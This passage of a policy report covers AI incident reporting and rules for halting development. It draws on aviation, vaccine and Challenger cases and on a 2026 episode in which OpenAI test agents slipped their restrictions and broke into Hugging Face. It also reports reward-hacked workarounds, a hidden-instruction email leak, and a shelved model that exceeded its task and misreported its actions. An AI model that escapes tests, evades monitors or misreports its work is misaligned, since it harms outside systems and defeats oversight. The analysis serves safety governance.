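According to GovAI, California officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report. Three of the state's four categories of reportable incident require actual harm of a kind that nobody suffered. Arnold and Llerena therefore examine the fourth, which covers deception, and find each part of it uncertain.

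The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, but they may have used every available means without deceiving anyone. The test was meant to measure hacking skill, so it was probably not "designed to elicit" an attack on a real company. The hardest requirement to meet is the increase in catastrophic risk, because the event caused limited financial damage and no injuries.

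In a technical report published a month after this analysis, OpenAI disclosed that the agents had also entered the company's own systems and read credentials for its security monitoring tool. That brings the event closer to an attack on the developer's controls, but a regulator would still have to establish deception and a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena object to this approach because people usually need the information in an incident report to decide whether such conditions are met.

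In Europe, OpenAI did notify the AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable, but that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta call the duty unclear, since the break-in killed or injured nobody, disrupted no critical infrastructure, infringed no fundamental right and did no serious harm to property. The Commission's non-binding guidance includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents. Some lawyers also argue that a research exemption puts such tests outside the Act, as The Next Web reported in October 2026.

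The AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta. The investigation was apparently not yet formal, because Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. The outcome may settle how far the Act covers models that escape during a developer's own tests.

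The laws in the table would not have solved the problem in Australia, because they require developers to inform their regulators, not a foreign government whose computers an agent has entered. OpenAI apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of finishing its internal investigation first. Article 73 already addresses this kind of delay by allowing an incomplete first report.

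A law requiring companies to report near misses during testing could have produced an earlier warning about OpenAI's agents. With a 15-day deadline, the alarm on 27 June would have had to be reported by 12 July, four days before Hugging Face announced the break-in. With a 72-hour deadline, the report would have been due by 30 June. But the staff on call had decided that the test could continue, so they might not have considered the alarm worth reporting. Even a prompt report would have helped only if somebody had read it and persuaded OpenAI to stop the test.

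A rule that requires reports only when an incident causes harm can leave the regulator unaware of repeated escapes. Suppose one escape in 20 causes enough harm to require a report. After ten escapes, there is still a 60% chance (0.95^10) that the regulator has heard of none. If the ten happened at five companies, each company might know of only two, and nobody would see that the companies had a common problem.

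Companies can share warnings voluntarily. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats to their models and dangerous capabilities. It adds that details of how they use the agreement are unclear. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a warning from one company would reach the others in time.

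### Public databases

Several organisations collect reports of AI incidents from public sources. Anyone can submit reports to the AI Incident Database, whose editors review them, and it includes events that nearly caused harm. The AIAAIC Repository also takes public submissions and includes potential harm. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor searches news coverage and uses the OECD's narrower definition of an incident.

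The editors of the AI Incident Database decide by hand whether each new report describes a known incident, which slows them down as reports increase. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that ranks earlier incidents by how closely their descriptions resemble the new report, so that an editor can check the most likely matches first. The researchers worked with 815 incidents and 3,805 reports from the database, about as many reports as NASA receives on aviation in two weeks.

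One entry concerns a robot that punctured a can of bear repellent in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey. Two linked news stories give different details of the event, but both mention that 54 workers were affected. News stories can establish how many people needed treatment, but they seldom include the records an engineer would need to find the cause.

Missing details can make different failures look alike. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle. Unexpected braking caused one, and a misidentified stop sign caused the other. If a database records only the vehicle, the injury and a broad technical cause, the two accidents may look like the same problem, although they need different repairs.

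The databases are also a poor guide to how common failures are. They contain what journalists noticed and volunteers submitted, so a strange accident at a famous company is much more likely to appear than a routine error at a small one. Nobody knows how many uses of AI went well in the same period. Even counting the failures is difficult, because a single faulty model can harm thousands of people in separate conversations. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether that is one incident or thousands, a question existing definitions do not resolve.

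The largest gap in incident reporting is near misses inside AI companies. The AI Incident Database would accept a report that an agent had briefly left a test environment without harming anyone, but a volunteer cannot submit an event that only the developer knows about.

### What investigators need

Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of an incident with an AI agent into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training data and standing instructions. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information available at the time. Cognitive errors are visible faults in how the agent noticed or interpreted information, made decisions or acted, though the researchers do not assume that agents think as people do.

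In 2025 researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal private information. Microsoft fixed the flaw, called EchoLeak, but public accounts do not explain why the model followed the instructions. It may have failed to distinguish them from its user's requests, or it may have distinguished them and followed them anyway. Better labelling of outside text might solve the first problem but not the second, so investigators need to separate the two causes.

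To find the cause, investigators need three kinds of information:

- **Activity logs** record what each part of the agent received and produced, including users' requests, outside documents, the model's written reasoning and its actions, with the time of each.
- **System documentation and access** cover the exact version of the model, how its developer trained it and what had changed recently. After a severe incident, investigators may also need access to the model itself so that they can reproduce the failure.
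- **Information about tools** covers what the agent could do with each tool, how it got permission, what the tool returned and which errors occurred.

An AI agent's written reasoning is useful to investigators but can mislead them, because it does not always match the process that produced the agent's answer. Investigators therefore have to compare the reasoning with the agent's actions.

OpenAI's investigation shows why the incident logs may not be enough on their own. The company found that its training might have encouraged some of the behaviour behind the July break-in. When the intended tools did not work in one training run, agents increasingly looked for workarounds, and some were rewarded for it. Somebody who examined only the July logs could have blamed the test environment and missed a cause that might affect later models. OpenAI also let METR, which evaluates AI models, investigate,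 but GovAI says the limited scope of such voluntary inquiries left important questions open.

Logs can be deleted before anyone asks for them. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept users' inputs and the model's outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its rules. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI can arrange for the company to store nothing. If people take 30 days on average to notice an incident, with the same chance of noticing it each day, logs kept for 30 days will be gone before anyone notices in about 37% of cases, and logs kept for 90 days in about 5%.

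Keeping all logs longer would expose more private conversations to theft or misuse. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer storage when an agent handles money or other sensitive matters. An ordinary incident report could contain edited logs, and investigators of a serious case could request the full ones.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's brief recommends that lawmakers in the EU and American states change their reporting rules in seven ways:

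1. Require reports of near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to establish whose AI agent took an action.
5. Specify which data frontier developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbours, which give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly.
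7. Require developers to plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two would close the gap that the July break-in exposed in California. Internal use matters because a developer's staff often work with more capable models than the public has, sometimes with fewer safeguards. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safety filters for the test to measure the models' full ability.

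Better attribution would help victims, who cannot ask an AI agent's developer to stop it or preserve its logs unless they know who the developer is. Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent had attacked it, but the public did not learn whose agent it was until OpenAI came forward.

The last recommendation may matter most, because aviation and nuclear engineers had reports of the faults behind TWA 514 and Three Mile Island before those accidents, but the warnings did not lead to changes in time. GovAI notes that even the EU does not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons by developers. California requires little more in a report than a date and a short summary, according to Arnold and Llerena. A regulator that received only that about the July break-in would not know how long the agents went undetected or how OpenAI planned to restart its tests safely.

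### Objections to wider reporting

Reporting an incident during an emergency takes time away from fixing it. Arnold and Llerena propose that developers send a simple notice first and the details after they have contained the problem. Developers would report less urgent events at regular intervals. This would reduce the work of reporting during an emergency, but small developers would still need staff to keep records and sort incidents.

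A requirement to report near misses could also overwhelm regulators with trivial cases. Suppose an AI service handles 100 million conversations a day, ten of which contain a dangerous failure. A monitor catches nine of the ten but also flags one in 10,000 harmless conversations. It produces about 10,000 alerts a day, and only about one in 1,100 is a real failure. If a person needs five minutes to check each alert, the company needs about 100 full-time reviewers. If the company passed every alert to a regulator instead, the regulator would have to do the same checking.

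Lawmakers can limit the number of reports by requiring them only for specific events, such as an agent leaving a test environment, and by letting companies group repeated failures with the same cause. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* draws on nine case studies from other safety-critical industries and considers how thresholds for mandatory reporting can work alongside voluntary reporting. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in dangerous fields or show that a safeguard failed. They also want regulators to be able to revise the list, because reports of the same kind of event may become much less informative as they accumulate.

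If a broad duty to report covers only what companies find, a developer with weak monitoring will report fewer near misses and look safer than a careful rival. The duty could then encourage companies to look less closely, so lawmakers would also need to set minimum standards for monitoring and tests.

Confidentiality is harder to settle, because an incident report may contain customers' conversations, trade secrets or details of an unrepaired security flaw. Publishing too much may help attackers, but other developers cannot correct the same fault if the regulator shares nothing. Arnold and Llerena want clear confidentiality rules, so that regulators can share details with other agencies and allied governments and publish what is safe to disclose. They point out that some American state laws restrict officials from sharing what they learn about companies' internal use of AI.

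Companies also worry that a report will be used against them. Under the Commission's reporting template for general-purpose models, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A company that reports can still be investigated or sued. In August 2026, after OpenAI had disclosed its part in the July break-in, the attorney general of Alabama subpoenaed it. Such inquiries can uncover facts that a company left out, but they may also lead other companies to disclose less.

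A safe harbour could reduce that fear if it worked like NASA's reporting system, which lets pilots avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation but not for a crime or an accident. An AI version could waive fines for near misses that developers report promptly, while leaving people free to sue over damage. The July break-in would be a difficult case because it was a near miss for the public but damaged Hugging Face.

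## Deciding to stop after a warning

A warning limits harm only if somebody stops the technology in time. In June 2026 OpenAI's monitor raised an alarm about the agents that later broke into Hugging Face, but the staff on call let the test continue. People in many industries make this mistake, because they have schedules to keep and early evidence is rarely conclusive.

A stopping rule has four parts. Somebody fixes a threshold in advance, as in a staged release. A named person has the authority to order a halt. That person has evidence that does not come only from people who want to continue. Finally, everyone knows the conditions for resuming use, because people hesitate to stop something if they cannot say when it will start again.

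### When stopping is worth the cost

Whoever receives a warning rarely knows whether it is real. They should stop if the expected harm of continuing until somebody finds the cause is greater than the cost of stopping for that long:

p × h × T > F + c × T

Here p is the chance that the warning is real, h is the harm per month if it is, and T is the time in months needed to find the cause. F is the one-time loss from stopping and restarting, and c is the benefit lost each month without the technology, including any harm it would have prevented.

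Suppose h is 50, c is 1, F is 2 and the investigation takes four months. Stopping is worthwhile if the warning has more than a 3% chance of being real. If restarting is difficult and F is 20, the chance must exceed 12%. An operator who has prepared an easy way to stop and restart can therefore act on much weaker evidence.

A fixed threshold leads to both needless stops and missed dangers, and moving it makes one error less common but the other more common. Suppose a regulator receives an average of 4 reports of illness a month if a product is safe and 10 if it is dangerous, and that the reports arrive at random. The product has a 10% chance of being dangerous. A needless stop causes a loss of 1, and the last two columns show the average loss from both errors if a missed danger causes a loss of 20 or 200.

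| Stop at | Chance of stopping a safe product | Chance of missing a dangerous one | Average cost if a miss costs 20 | Average cost if a miss costs 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 reports | 57% | 1% | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| 6 reports | 21% | 7% | 0.33 | 1.54 |
| 8 reports | 5% | 22% | 0.49 | 4.45 |
| 10 reports | 0.8% | 46% | 0.92 | 9.17 |

If the loss from a miss is 20, the best threshold is 6 reports. If the loss is 200, the best threshold is 4, although more than half of all safe products would reach it in a given month. People who run a powerful technology should therefore expect most of their stops to turn out unnecessary, and a false alarm does not prove that the threshold was too low.

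More evidence reduces both errors. A regulator that waits two months and stops a product at 13 reports would stop 6% of safe products and miss 4% of dangerous ones. But people would keep using a dangerous product for the extra month.

### RotaShield

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in small children. American regulators licensed the first vaccine against it, RotaShield, in August 1998. In the trials, 5 of about 10,000 vaccinated infants and 1 of about 4,600 infants given a placebo had developed intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one part of the bowel slides into the next. The difference could easily have been due to chance, so officials listed the condition as a possible side effect and watched for more cases.

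By July 1999 the national reporting system for vaccine side effects had received 15 reports of intussusception, a type of bowel obstruction, in infants given the rotavirus vaccine. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) calculated that about that many cases would occur by chance in the week after vaccination, given the 1.5 million doses that infants had received. But doctors report only some of the cases they see, and most of the 15 had followed the first of the three doses, which chance would not explain. On 16 July the CDC recommended that doctors suspend the vaccine until at least November. Rotavirus is mainly a winter disease in the United States, so a summer pause reduced protection only slightly.

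The CDC used the pause to compare infants who had the condition with similar infants who did not. The manufacturer withdrew RotaShield in October. In 2001 Trudy Murphy and colleagues estimated that the vaccine had caused one case for every 4,670 to 9,474 infants vaccinated, and experts later settled on about one in 10,000. By the rule of three, a trial would need about 30,000 vaccinated infants to have a 95% chance of including at least one such case. The makers of the next two rotavirus vaccines each ran a trial with more than 60,000 infants.

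The suspension worked well for American children, who seldom died of rotavirus and could usually get treatment for a blocked bowel. But the ethicist Charles Weijer argued in the *BMJ* in 2000 that the vaccine's benefits might outweigh its risks in poor countries. By a 2003 estimate, rotavirus killed about one child in 300 in developing countries. Among a million infants there, a vaccine that prevented half of those deaths would save about 1,700 lives. It would also cause about 100 bowel obstructions, but even if all of those children died for lack of surgery, the vaccine would prevent far more deaths than it caused.

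The American decision did not bind other governments, but they were reluctant to give their children a vaccine that the United States had rejected, and the manufacturer stopped making it. Results from the large trials of the vaccine's successors did not appear until 2006. The CDC was right to pause on weak evidence. But the last part of the stopping rule was flawed, because nobody had arranged for the vaccine to return in the places where it would have done the most good.

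### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people. A flight-control program that relied on a single sensor had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. In November the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond, while Boeing worked on new software.

By early December the FAA had estimated internally that the fault, if left uncorrected, would cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, even assuming that 99 crews in 100 would react properly within ten seconds. The public learned of this estimate a year later, at a congressional hearing. The aircraft kept flying until an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people.

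The figure of fifteen crashes covered about 4,800 aircraft over 45 years. If the fleet had been that large throughout, this would be one crash for every 14,000 years of flying by a single aircraft. With roughly 350 aircraft in service, the next crash would have been about 40 years away on average, and the chance of one before March was only about 1%. Although the lifetime total was alarming, the low short-term risk could seem to support leaving the aircraft in service while Boeing finished the repair.

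The FAA's estimate depended mainly on its assumption about pilots, which the Lion Air crash had already cast doubt on. One crash in a small fleet, less than 18 months after the first passenger flight, suggested a much higher crash rate. A single crash is weak evidence of a rate, but the FAA also knew of a specific fault that could cause another. If it had allowed even a modest chance that most crews could not cope, the expected harm over those months would have been many times larger.

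After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft within a day and most other countries soon followed. The FAA said on 12 March that it had found no basis for grounding it, but did so the next day, after satellite data and evidence from the wreckage linked the two crashes. The other regulators had not waited for proof of danger because they required proof that the aircraft was safe. The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States and cost Boeing about $20 billion, probably far more than an early pause to correct the software would have cost.

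### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

The space shuttle's two booster rockets were built in segments, with a pair of rubber O-rings sealing each joint. Under the design, hot gas was never supposed to reach the rings. Engineers found gas damage to a ring after the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, and again after several later flights.

Engineers investigated each time they found a damaged ring, concluded that a ring would still seal with more damage than they had seen, and noted that every joint had a second ring. The shuttle then flew again and came back, which seemed to confirm their reasoning. In July 1985, after a flight on which gas had burned through one ring, NASA formally barred further launches until somebody dealt with the problem. The manager responsible for the boosters then waived the restriction for one flight after another.

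On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's boosters, advised NASA to postpone the next day's launch of *Challenger*. They feared that cold would stiffen the rubber rings that sealed the booster joints, and did not want to launch below 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12°C), the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. NASA managers challenged the evidence. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers, and *Challenger* took off at about 36 degrees (2°C). A joint leaked, the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people aboard died.

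The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She called the process behind it the normalization of deviance. People see a departure from their own standard, study it, decide that the risk is acceptable and carry on. When nothing terrible happens, the departure becomes the new standard, and they judge the next departure against it. Vaughan found that the engineers and managers had mostly followed NASA's procedures. On her account, appointing more careful managers would not have solved the problem, because the people who took each step were already careful.

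The presidential commission that investigated the accident put more of the blame on managers. It concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position, against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. The two explanations are compatible. Years of accepted damage had left the engineers without a clear limit to point to, so on the evening before the launch they had to prove under pressure that it was unsafe, and they could not.

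The 24 earlier flights without a disaster were much weaker evidence of safety than they seemed, because by the rule of three they exclude only a risk above about 12% per flight. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, objected to an argument that a ring had a safety factor of three because gas had eroded only a third of the way through it. The design allowed no erosion, so any erosion meant that the engineers had misunderstood something.

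NASA and Thiokol also had better evidence than they used. When they looked for an effect of temperature, they compared only the flights that had damaged rings, and those had occurred in both warm and cool weather. When the commission included the undamaged flights, it found ring damage on 4 of the 21 launches at 61 degrees Fahrenheit (16°C) or above, and on every colder launch.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

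OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities. The company will not release a model that reaches the "High" threshold until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A model that reaches "Critical" needs such safeguards even during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can approve or reject, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

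OpenAI acted on the higher threshold in August 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The company treated that possibility as enough to require its strictest safeguards. It had stopped some research runs right after the Hugging Face break-in, and it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It then let each workload resume only after checking that it met the new security requirements. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI released the model as GPT-6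 Astra in early September, after additional safety tests.

OpenAI also adopted a stopping rule for individual training runs and tests. Its monitoring system is meant to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If the alert suggests that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they cannot, the company expects them to pause the activity.

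This rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, unlike the discussion before the *Challenger* launch. Under such a rule, the June alarm would have stopped the test unless staff had shown that the alarm was false. An hour may still be too long if an agent can do serious damage in minutes. If nearly all alerts turn out to be false, staff may get used to dismissing them quickly, as NASA got used to damaged seals. Forlini adds that outsiders could not tell whether the new measures were adequate, because OpenAI had not yet published a full account of the break-in.

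On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). It did worse than its predecessor in two tests, which measured whether it stayed within the task it had permission to do and whether it accurately reported what it had done, according to Kanchwala (2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). These faults are worse together, because a model that misreports its actions corrupts the evidence people would use to stop it from overstepping its task.

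Comparing a model's safety with its predecessor's is a useful check, but a company also needs a fixed minimum standard. If each version only has to be about as safe as the last, small declines can add up without any release failing the test, much as each damaged O-ring made damage to the next one seem normal.

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. OpenAI chooses the tests, interprets the results and loses the revenue if it stops. This time it stopped anyway, but another company, or OpenAI in a harder year, might judge the same results differently.

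On the day it confirmed the cancellation, OpenAI also proposed a stricter rule for training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, under which no frontier reinforcement learning run would continue without structured safety documentation. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case like those used in other dangerous industries, which is a structured argument from evidence that a system's risk is acceptable. OpenAI concedes that a safety case for AI is hard to make as rigorous as one for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour nobody has seen before.

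### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, setting out capability levels and the safeguards each would require. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to temporarily pause training more powerful models if Anthropic could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that promise.

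Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for the revision. First, its thresholds proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were unclear, and more powerful models exist by the time such studies end. Second, governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth and had done little about AI safety. Third, a company acting alone might be unable to meet the requirements for the most capable models. For example, RAND judged that protecting a model's weights from the most capable attackers was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

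An Anthropic executive said it made no sense to make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A company that stops alone bears the whole loss from stopping but removes only part of the danger, because its rivals may soon build a similar model. If those rivals are less careful, a pause that gives them the lead could increase the danger.

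In place of the old commitment, Anthropic separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It publishes safety goals, which it calls nonbinding, and grades its own progress. Every three to six months it also publishes a report on the risks of its models, and outside experts must review the report in certain circumstances. These measures give outsiders better evidence, but they include no rule for when anyone must stop.

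Critics objected mainly to the broken promise. One of them, in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a 2026 LessWrong post, recalled that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that people should hold it to account. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some no longer believed any AI company's safety promises.

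Anthropic's first reason is the weakest argument for dropping a pause. A threshold can require a stop whenever a company cannot show that a model is below it, and OpenAI treated Astra in roughly this way six months later. Anthropic itself had applied stricter safeguards when it was unsure. The argument about competitors is stronger, and OpenAI's two-week pause does not refute it, because a short pause harms a company far less than one that lasts until somebody solves a hard problem. But companies commit to stopping in advance because stopping will hurt them when the time comes. Anthropic announced the change openly and before it reached the most demanding levels, unlike the NASA manager who waived one launch restriction after another. Outsiders still learned that a company can remove its own threshold. Anthropic did delay its next training run in November, but voluntarily.

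At a staff meeting in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a voluntary pause that rival companies would make together. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that competitors may struggle to agree. They would need a shared threshold and a way to check that everyone had stopped.

### Who else can order a halt

The FAA can ground an aircraft over its manufacturer's objections, and the American drug regulator can suspend a vaccine's licence. Governments have much less power over frontier AI.

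The European Commission has the clearest authority. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand that a developer restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it, and can fine a developer that refuses. In China, rules in force since 2023 let regulators order a company to suspend a generative AI service offered to the public.

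The United States has no federal law that requires approval for a frontier model or gives an agency a specific power to stop one. California's SB 53 lets the state fine a developer that breaks the law's reporting and transparency rules, but does not let it block a release. A court hearing a lawsuit could order a company to stop, though usually only after someone had shown that harm was likely.

American officials have relied on requests instead. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, with the government approving access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). In August a White House official said that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration of its plan to delay Astra, according to *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026). A company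 that has government contracts and faces pending regulation has good reason to cooperate, but it can still refuse a request, and officials may not hear of a danger in time to make one.

The European and Chinese powers mainly apply to models and services that a company offers to others. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested. When something goes wrong during a test, the developer's own staff may be the only people who know and the only ones who can stop it quickly.
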